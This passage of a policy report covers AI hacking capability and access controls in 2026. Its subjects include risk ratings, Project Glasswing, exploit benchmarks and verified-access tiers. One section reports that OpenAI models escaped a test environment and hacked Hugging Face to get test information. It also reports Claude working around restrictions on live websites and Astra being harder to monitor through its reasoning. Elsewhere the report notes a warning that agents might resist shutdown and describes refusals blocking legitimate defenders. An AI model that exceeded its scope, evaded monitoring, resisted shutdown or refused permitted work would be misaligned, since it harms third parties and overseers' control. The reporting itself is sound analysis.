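| Capture-the-flag challenges at professional level | About the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Planning and running a whole campaign against real, untidy systems |
| CVE-Bench, which tests consistency in finding and exploiting known types of flaw | 87% | 90% | Everything except web applications, including operating systems |
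| Cyber range with 15 simulated attacks | 53% | 80% | Defenders who might interrupt the attack, and the clutter of a network that people use |

A simulated attack in the range counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the 80% means it could complete 12 of the 15 attacks at least occasionally. In two of them, the model first found an unintended weakness in the test equipment, and OpenAI had to repair the test.

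Because the tests leave out so much, OpenAI treats passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one test, which, with other evidence, had let the company rule out a High rating. GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December, had not been consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out a High rating, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. It still chose to apply the safeguards for a High model, having announced in December that it was preparing as if each new model might reach this level.

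Public descriptions of the model left out this distinction. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the company's first "that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Just Security then wrote that OpenAI had "determined" that the model could do what the definition describes, which the system card does not support.

Some evidence in the card points the other way. Irregular gave the model a separate set of scenarios that require many stages of an attack under realistic conditions, and the model completed none. On three sets of narrower challenges, it succeeded 86%, 72% and 53% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100%, 80% and 53% on the same sets, though Irregular ran it with different supporting software. In its *Model Evaluation*, Irregular called a High rating a conservative way to release a model and thought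 GPT-5.3-Codex would mainly help moderately skilled attackers, and experts with specific, narrow tasks.

OpenAI's choice was still reasonable, because waiting for proof could have done far more harm than rating the model too cautiously. An overly cautious rating would subject some security professionals to unnecessary monitoring and identity checks, but the proof might have come from a serious attack. However, outsiders learn less from a precautionary rating. A hospital that learned of a High rating in February 2026 could not tell whether attackers could now automate a break-in or OpenAI's tests had become too easy to settle the question.

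### How fast the deadline moved

A rating describes one model, while defenders also need to know how quickly the next ones will improve. AISI estimated this by finding how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, and then the longest tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as it later reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

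Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes almost five doublings, which would take more than three years at the November rate and just under two at the February rate. The faster rate would leave much less time for repairs. Both figures are uncertain because AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones, which understates what the new ones can do.

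A report published in March 2026, which Just Security summarised, used trends like these to estimate that "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" might be feasible between 2028 and 2030. Such agents could run a whole campaign by themselves, of the kind that now takes a team of experienced hackers several months and about a million dollars. States would have strong reasons to build them, since a shortage of skilled people often limits how many operations a state can run at once. Criminal groups could get them later as costs fell. The report also warned that a state might lose control of its own agent, because the abilities that let the agent evade an enemy's defences could help it resist being switched off. It recommended more testing on realistic attacks with many stages, and more help for defenders with few resources.

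Their dates assumed that the length of the tasks AI could complete would double every seven months for software engineering and every eight for hacking. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time was already much shorter, and progress was faster still with the next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They completed almost all of AISI's longest tasks even with the token limit, so the institute could no longer measure the full extent of their abilities. By July 2026 several companies were building harder tests, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), and AISI was adding active defenders to its ranges.

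## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview goes to selected defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. The company thought the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a comparable one. This was close to Deny by Default, the strictest approach in the 2025 framework for differential access.

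By then Anthropic had used the model for several weeks and found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that maintainers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the description, a kind of digital fingerprint. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the description existed in April.

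### Who got in, and on what terms

Nine of the 11 launch partners were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and the bank JPMorganChase. Just over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most of the 11 launch partners fit the framework's description of Keystone Defenders.

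Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* had reported earlier that spring that the US administration was opposing a plan to add 70. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which were mostly missing from the first group. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, a standard that a small hospital could not meet but its software supplier might. It estimated that for most of the members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

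Members were to use the model for defence. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs, and simulate attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised to publish its own report within 90 days. The organisations that joined in June also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement does not list them.

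Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 members. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, an attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges that used the full 100 million tokens allowed would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers handle the large number of new findings.

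Members received a version without the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. This version still refused some legitimate work, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, found that the model might refuse a task once and do an equivalent one another time. The company concluded that the refusals were too inconsistent to make the model safe for general release.

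### Was the model a step up?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Mythos Preview. In April, it reported that an early version finished The Last Ones, a cyber range that takes 32 steps to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But it failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems.

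In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the early Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, a gap of three successes could easily be luck, so the range results alone do not show how far ahead the newer version was.

Two academic benchmarks from May separate the models more clearly. In both, the model starts with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It leaves V8's usual defences switched on and grades each attempt on 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who can take full control using any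 of the 41 flaws.

Mythos Preview got full control with 18 of the flaws. None of the eight public models did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did with one flaw when it used OpenAI's own software tools. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. All the models could see the patch, so the test closely resembles the dangerous period between a patch's release and its installation.

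*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of software, using 898 real flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and 161 open-source projects. Each model had two hours per flaw, with the standard defences switched off in the main test. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. With the defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, exploiting 22 flaws compared with 12.

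Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials for both benchmarks itself because outsiders could not freely use the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic then sent the full ExploitBench transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Results checked this way are weaker evidence than a test run entirely by outsiders, such as AISI's, but much stronger than a company's unsupported claim.

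In June the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. The group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had called the two models equal because they had seen scores for the early version of Mythos Preview, or scores on tests that both models had nearly maxed out. Epoch identified the newer version as the one that Glasswing members received. Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploitation, so the seven-month lead reflects a jump in that skill and is little evidence of how well the model finds flaws.

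### What the partners found

Anthropic reported on 22 May that, after a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, and that several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The table shows who counted the main results and how far an outsider could check them.

| Result | Who counted | What an outsider could check |
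|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws across all partners | Anthropic, from partners' findings | Only the total, since Anthropic published no list |
| 2,000 flaws at Cloudflare, 400 of them high or critical | Cloudflare | Its description of how it searched |
| 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 | Mozilla | The repaired code, which is public, but not who or what found each flaw |
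| 1,587 real flaws among 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical in open-source projects | Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic | The flaws that have public advisories |

The outside firms' work gives some idea of how far to trust the partners' total of 10,000 findings. Of the open-source findings they examined, the firms and Anthropic confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' findings anyone had checked. If none had been, and the model was equally accurate, about 6,200 would keep their high or critical rating, which is still a large number for one month.

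Firefox offers the closest thing to a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find the 271 it fixed two releases later. This was not a controlled experiment, because Mozilla's engineers had more practice by then and the two searches may not have been equally thorough. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, but no human team could have found so many so fast.

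The reports had also improved. Only a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI-written reports as "unwanted slop", according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anyone could produce one quickly, but maintainers needed much longer to discover that it was wrong. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's reports contained fewer vague suspicions and often came with a working demonstration, so Cloudflare's staff could decide faster whether to fix a bug or dismiss the report.

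### Could older models have found the same flaws?

Epoch AI calculated that public records of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations also surged, to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing brought a lot of money as well as a new model. The partners might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on searching with an older model. Epoch could not separate the effect of the money from that of the model because no benchmark at the time was hard enough to distinguish the best models at finding flaws in source code.

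The best evidence that older tools were already good comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly searched the code with several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it may have had few serious flaws left to find.

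The security company AISLE made a stronger claim. It gave eight inexpensive open-weight models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But because AISLE had selected the relevant code for them, the test left out much of the work of searching a large program for a flaw. AISLE also sells a service for repairing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe they can manage without Mythos Preview.

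Cloudflare's experience falls between these two. When it ran other leading models on its own code with the same supporting software, they found a fair number of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. However, they usually didn't show whether an attacker could combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which Mythos Preview could show. Epoch likewise concluded that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

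This uneven improvement somewhat strengthens the case for restricting access. A company outside Project Glasswing could still use a public model to find many of the flaws in its code, though it would spend more time on false alarms. An attacker with the same model would lack the ability that had improved most, which is turning a flaw into a working exploit.

### Objections to a small, selected group

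In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the widely repeated claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was "just not true". He found something "fishy" in data that showed so many flaws and so few patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. In April, by contrast, he had called the 271 flaws found in Firefox "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

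Schneier was right that outsiders could not verify the total of 10,000. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could have published the number of findings per partner, or the share that a person had confirmed, without exposing anyone. The small number of patches refers to open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, partly because they could not keep up and partly because much of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained. Mozilla had fixed all 271 of its own flaws.

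Epoch's review only partly supports Schneier on the claim that Mythos Preview was superior. It found no proof that the model was much better at finding flaws for the same money, but it did not prove that the model was no better. One of Schneier's readers commented that, without the missing data, he could not call the claim false either. There was already good independent evidence of a large improvement in exploiting flaws when Schneier wrote.

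The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, objected that the selection helped large firms by giving them the best tools first while smaller companies had to wait. It also argued that access for everyone would favour defence. If a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can search its own private code directly and permanently repair the flaws it finds. As Lohn had noted in 2025, this advantage does not extend to open-source software. The bank must also repair its flaws before the attacker finds one.

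Anthropic answered that repairs at the largest firms protect the many organisations that use their products. A small hospital gains more from a safer operating system than from a model it has no staff to run. The argument holds for widely used software when customers install the patches. It doesn't apply to a small company that wrote its own booking system, or to a medium-sized supplier with capable engineers but too few customers to interest Anthropic. For them, Anthropic offered a search tool built on its public models, and the tool's users had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic also agreed that the group was much too small, saying in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time.

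A few people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, even though Anthropic had released it only to selected defenders. One of them worked for an outside contractor, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group had used the model regularly since then and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems or gone beyond one vendor's environment, according to The Next Web.

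If that is correct, nobody copied the model, and Anthropic could still cut off the intruders. But the weak point was a supplier, not one of the 50 chosen organisations, so vetting the members alone would not have prevented the intrusion. With four times as many members, there are also more employees and contractors to watch. Sharing the model with hundreds of thousands of organisations in the same way would make leaks almost certain, which is one reason wider access needs safeguards in the model as well as checks on its users.

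### What the restriction bought

Just Security argued that restricting the model "only buys time". It said OpenAI and Google would probably develop models with similar abilities, and that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading US models within months, partly by training their own models on the US models' answers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and presented Project Glasswing as a way to use that time.

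Counting from the launch in April, that forecast implies a head start of about 8 to 14 months. In the earlier image library example, the hospital was protected 152 days after the researcher reported the flaw. If rivals caught up at the beginning of December, such a hospital would be patched in time for a flaw reported in April, but not for one reported after early July. The forecast was about when many companies would catch up, so the first rival could do so sooner. By May, GPT-5.5 had already equalled the early Mythos Preview on AISI's network range.

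OpenAI used the prospect of rivals catching up to argue for wider distribution. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, the company rejected both unrestricted release and a model "confined to a small number of selected organizations". It argued that criminals could already do real harm with less capable systems, so the priority should be to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme had several tiers, from individuals securing their own code to companies protecting millions of others. More powerful or less restricted models came with stricter identity checks, security commitments and monitoring. Few small hospitals and water utilities could run such models themselves, so they would get help through security companies and government-supported programmes.

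The argument about less capable systems also weakens OpenAI's case a little. If those systems are good enough for criminals, they should be good enough for much defensive work, so excluded defenders lose less by waiting for the best model. OpenAI's stronger point is that 50 or even 200 organisations cannot repair everything that matters in a few months. But wider access depends on working safeguards and identity checks, and in May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such models publicly.

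The two companies' approaches to release soon became more similar. In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and also began with a vetted group. The R Street Institute noted that many of the group's members were already in Project Glasswing. On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards on its most advanced hacking abilities.

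## June to November 2026: access by verified identity, or to finished results only

The release of Claude Fable 5 was the first of several steps towards wider access. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI widened access to expert-level hacking ability in three ways. They released models to the public with automatic filters. They also offered verified access, which gave people who proved their identity and purpose a version that refused less. Anthropic also began running its strongest model on customers' code and giving them only the results.

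### Public models behind filters

The filters are safety classifiers, which block or redirect risky requests or answers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Fable 5's safeguards blocked dual-use security work. The company's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model instead.

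Anthropic divides the requests it blocks into two classes, which the software security company Cycode summarised when it joined Anthropic's verification programme. Some, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have almost no defensive use, and Anthropic blocks them for everyone. Others, such as exploiting a vulnerability, have a clear defensive use but could do serious harm. Anthropic blocks these by default and unblocks them for verified users.

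This leaves a lot of ordinary work open to everyone. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, any user could review code, look for flaws in their own source code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. The filters might interrupt someone analysing malicious software or testing whether an attacker could use a flaw. A volunteer maintaining the image library in the earlier example could therefore ask a public model to find and repair the mistake, but might get no help proving it was dangerous.

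A filter of this kind relies mostly on the request itself, so if a researcher and a criminal send the same request, it must allow both or block both. Verified access gives the developer a reason to treat the two users differently.

### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the criteria for the programme's invitation-only tier or explained how its classifiers would distinguish research from an attack in real time.

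By May the programme had three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared them using one published flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration of the flaw but offered to help check whether the user's software was affected. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the demonstration and ran it in a test environment, but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do that too. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

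In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work with general-purpose models, and most applicants start there. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission or research new flaws, and it adds models trained specifically for security. The first new model for Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

To show what each tier unlocked, OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

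| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference to these requests because the model's training still led it to refuse. A professional who tests networks by attacking them would gain very little from Blue. The figures don't cover everyday defence, such as reviewing code, because OpenAI chose the kind of requests Red is meant for. They also measure only whether a model responds, regardless of the quality of the response.

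According to OpenAI, at the end of November approval for Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the organisation also had Red. A hospital's security team with Blue alone therefore had to choose between Astra, OpenAI's most capable general model, and a model that would refuse less.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had a single tier, which reduced the safeguards on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model it had withheld from the public in April.

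Defense Access covers the daily work of a security team, including responding to break-ins and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access, which an organisation can give to up to 75 people, adds penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and developing exploits. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Project Glasswing's members move into this tier. A power company does not qualify for it merely by running a grid, and Anthropic expects most such companies to need only Defense Access.

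Some uses, including extortion, physical damage and knocking services offline, remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic may also turn down an organisation if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity, or if a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It takes more care with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, since they are more likely to pass the ability on or use it for something else.

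Google set up a similar arrangement in September. Its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

### Results without the model

Both verification programmes still let a user type instructions to a powerful model. Anthropic considers this the riskiest part, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Claude Mythos 5's work to customers who could not use the model directly.

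The service, Claude Security, is for organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. A user selects a collection of the organisation's code, and Mythos 5 searches it for flaws. For each flaw, the user gets a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. The user cannot ask Mythos 5 a follow-up question or tell it to write an exploit. If the user wants help with the patch, it comes from a different Claude model that the organisation already has, and a person must approve the change.

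Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products on the same principle. A hospital might buy a tool that lists suggested patches without using the model directly. The security company would have to restrict the model to that task, so the hospital's staff would not need Anthropic's approval or the skill to direct a hacking model.

Results can still help an attacker, just as a published patch can. If a criminal submitted a stolen program, or an open-source library that thousands of companies use, Claude Security's report would save them much of the work of finding vulnerabilities, though they would still have to write the exploit. Limiting the service to customers' own code reduces the danger further, if Anthropic can tell whose code it is.

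The service also does less than verified access. It can search source code, but a team handling a break-in needs to ask new questions as it learns more, and a penetration tester needs to examine running systems. Most clinics own no source code, so the service can help them only through their software suppliers.

### The two programmes compared

The table shows the rules at the start of December 2026, according to OpenAI's help pages (including *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*) and the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

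| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults on a paid plan, for Blue only; organisations, for Blue or Red | Individuals on a paid plan, for Defense only; organisations, for any tier if they have an Enterprise or developer account |
| Permitted work | Blue: code review, triage, malware analysis, incident response. Red: authorised attack tests and vulnerability research | Defense: similar to Blue. Red Team: authorised attack tests and exploit development. Specialized: the same on critical systems |
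| Login rules | Individuals: a physical security key and another secure login method. Organisations with Red: a single company login system | Defense: a second proof of identity, which must resist phishing from 15 December. Higher tiers: also company-controlled devices and background checks |
| Data retention | OpenAI may keep data unless the customer separately arranges otherwise | Required, except for organisations that already have an exemption |
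| Work for customers | Forbidden; a separate partner programme exists | Allowed with separate approval for each service; some defensive products also qualify |

Phishing means tricking people into giving away their login details. A physical security key resists phishing because the secret stays on the device, so the user has no password to reveal.

### A three-person firm applies to both

Suppose three people run a security firm for 20 small clinics. They sort alerts, check whether newly published flaws affect the clinics, and once a year try to break into each clinic's network with its written permission. The firm is four years old, and two of the three hold certificates in penetration testing.

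OpenAI might well approve the firm for Blue, but only to protect the firm's own systems. Its rules limit Daybreak to internal work and exclude "externally offered security services". The clinics' written permission does not change this, because it satisfies a different rule, that users may test only systems they own or have authority to test. The firm could ask to join OpenAI's partner programme, or each clinic could apply for itself, though the clinics hired the firm because they have nobody to do this work.

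The firm applies to Anthropic as a business, with its registration number and a description of its work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. The firm then submits a second application, which takes about a week, to use Claude for its customers. Its staff must operate the model and review everything it produces before a clinic receives it. If Anthropic meets its targets, the firm can use Claude to sort the clinics' alerts about nine days after first applying.

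The annual break-in tests require Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. This firm has none, so it must show that it has been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, name two certified testers, and supply a client reference or an edited report from the past year. It must also confirm that it has checked its staff's backgrounds and controls their devices. The review is meant to take two weeks, but high demand was causing delays in December. Approval to sell the tests would take about another week, so the firm would wait at least three weeks.

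A rule that asks for two certified testers is easy for a company with 50 testers to meet and hard for one with three. If only one of the firm's three testers were certified, it would fall short, however good its work. But a criminal can register a company and put up a website fairly cheaply, so Anthropic needs some evidence that is harder to fake. At OpenAI, the firm's problem is whom it works for, which extra evidence about its staff would not change.

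### Models that left their authorised scope

Verification can establish who is using a model and what they have permission to test, but the model may still attack something else. In July two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

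OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and that its agents had also entered other outside systems. Nobody had stolen an account or asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so stricter checks on customers would not have prevented the breach.

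At least one other developer had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute identified 19 cases, in controlled cyber ranges, in which models went beyond the scope of a test that began in late July. OpenAI disclosed that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

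### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI delayed its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. The rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Safeguards during development matter because a model can do damage before any customer has it, as one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach did.

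Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, first to organisations in Daybreak and then to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as a possible risk. The model's refusals therefore depend partly on who the user is, even for people who have never applied for verified access.

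OpenAI also checked how Astra behaved on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its own coding work. Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. Reading that reasoning is one way to notice that a model is about to leave its assigned task.

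On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. The company also rated this model Critical. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 48.5% on the ExploitGym benchmark, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). These scores are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's result in May, because OpenAI had since built its own version of the benchmark.

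OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla soon released fixes for many of them. In the Linux kernel, the model produced working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 in a similar study in July.

Irregular, an outside evaluator, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable with Astra, though better at long tasks with many steps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). Neither model could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges, so a Critical rating does not mean that the model can defeat every good defence.

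At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber. By default, requests from customers' own software had to come from network addresses that OpenAI had approved. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks, but at the end of November organisations still needed approval separate from their Red membership.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, one of the model's main purposes was to stay within the scope that researchers set. To measure this, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the model a difficult assignment, placed poorly protected services around the real target, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber committed a violation in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none when OpenAI added its safety instructions.

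That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed both the training and the test, and real networks offer opportunities to break the rules that the test may not include. At a rate of 0.07%, a company that ran 10,000 tasks without the safety instructions would still expect about seven violations. Even a score of zero does not establish that a model is reliable outside the test, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned about similar tests of Astra. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, limit what the model can reach, and watch what it does, which a three-person firm may find harder than getting approved.

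### The price of checking everyone

These safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August many defenders were getting frequent refusals from all the leading models. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to respond to the July breach, running it on its own computers so that no outside provider could block its requests. Approval reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In July Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users.

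Members lose some privacy because a single request may seem harmless even when the series it belongs to is plainly an attack. A developer that deletes each request immediately may never notice the attack, so Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, and its staff can review what the automatic checks flag. For the firm in the example, those records could describe unrepaired flaws at 20 clinics and perhaps include patients' details. A clinic might reasonably refuse to allow this, and the records would be valuable to a thief.

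Both companies are working on a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse across several requests without breaking the promise to keep no customer data. OpenAI generally requires it for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber under that promise. Anthropic plans to let some organisations store the data in systems they control. Records would still be kept, but the customer would have more say over them.

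Stolen accounts are a more familiar danger, and an account that can direct an expert-level hacking model is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Physical security keys make such accounts much harder to steal. Anthropic also requires the digital keys that connect customers' software to its models to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Neither measure stops an approved employee from misusing the model. The developers depend on monitoring to catch that, which is another reason they want to keep data.

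Strict login rules can also lock out honest users. According to OpenAI, someone who loses all their login methods must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, which is a long delay during a break-in. Someone who has lost the recovery keys too may never get the account back. OpenAI also once removed Blue access from some individuals after correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

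People who are hard to verify may never get verified access. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, even if they have found many serious flaws. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which would exclude an open-source maintainer who wants to remain pseudonymous. OpenAI does not accept anyone under 18, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. These people can still use the public models, so they lose most when their work involves proving that a flaw is exploitable.

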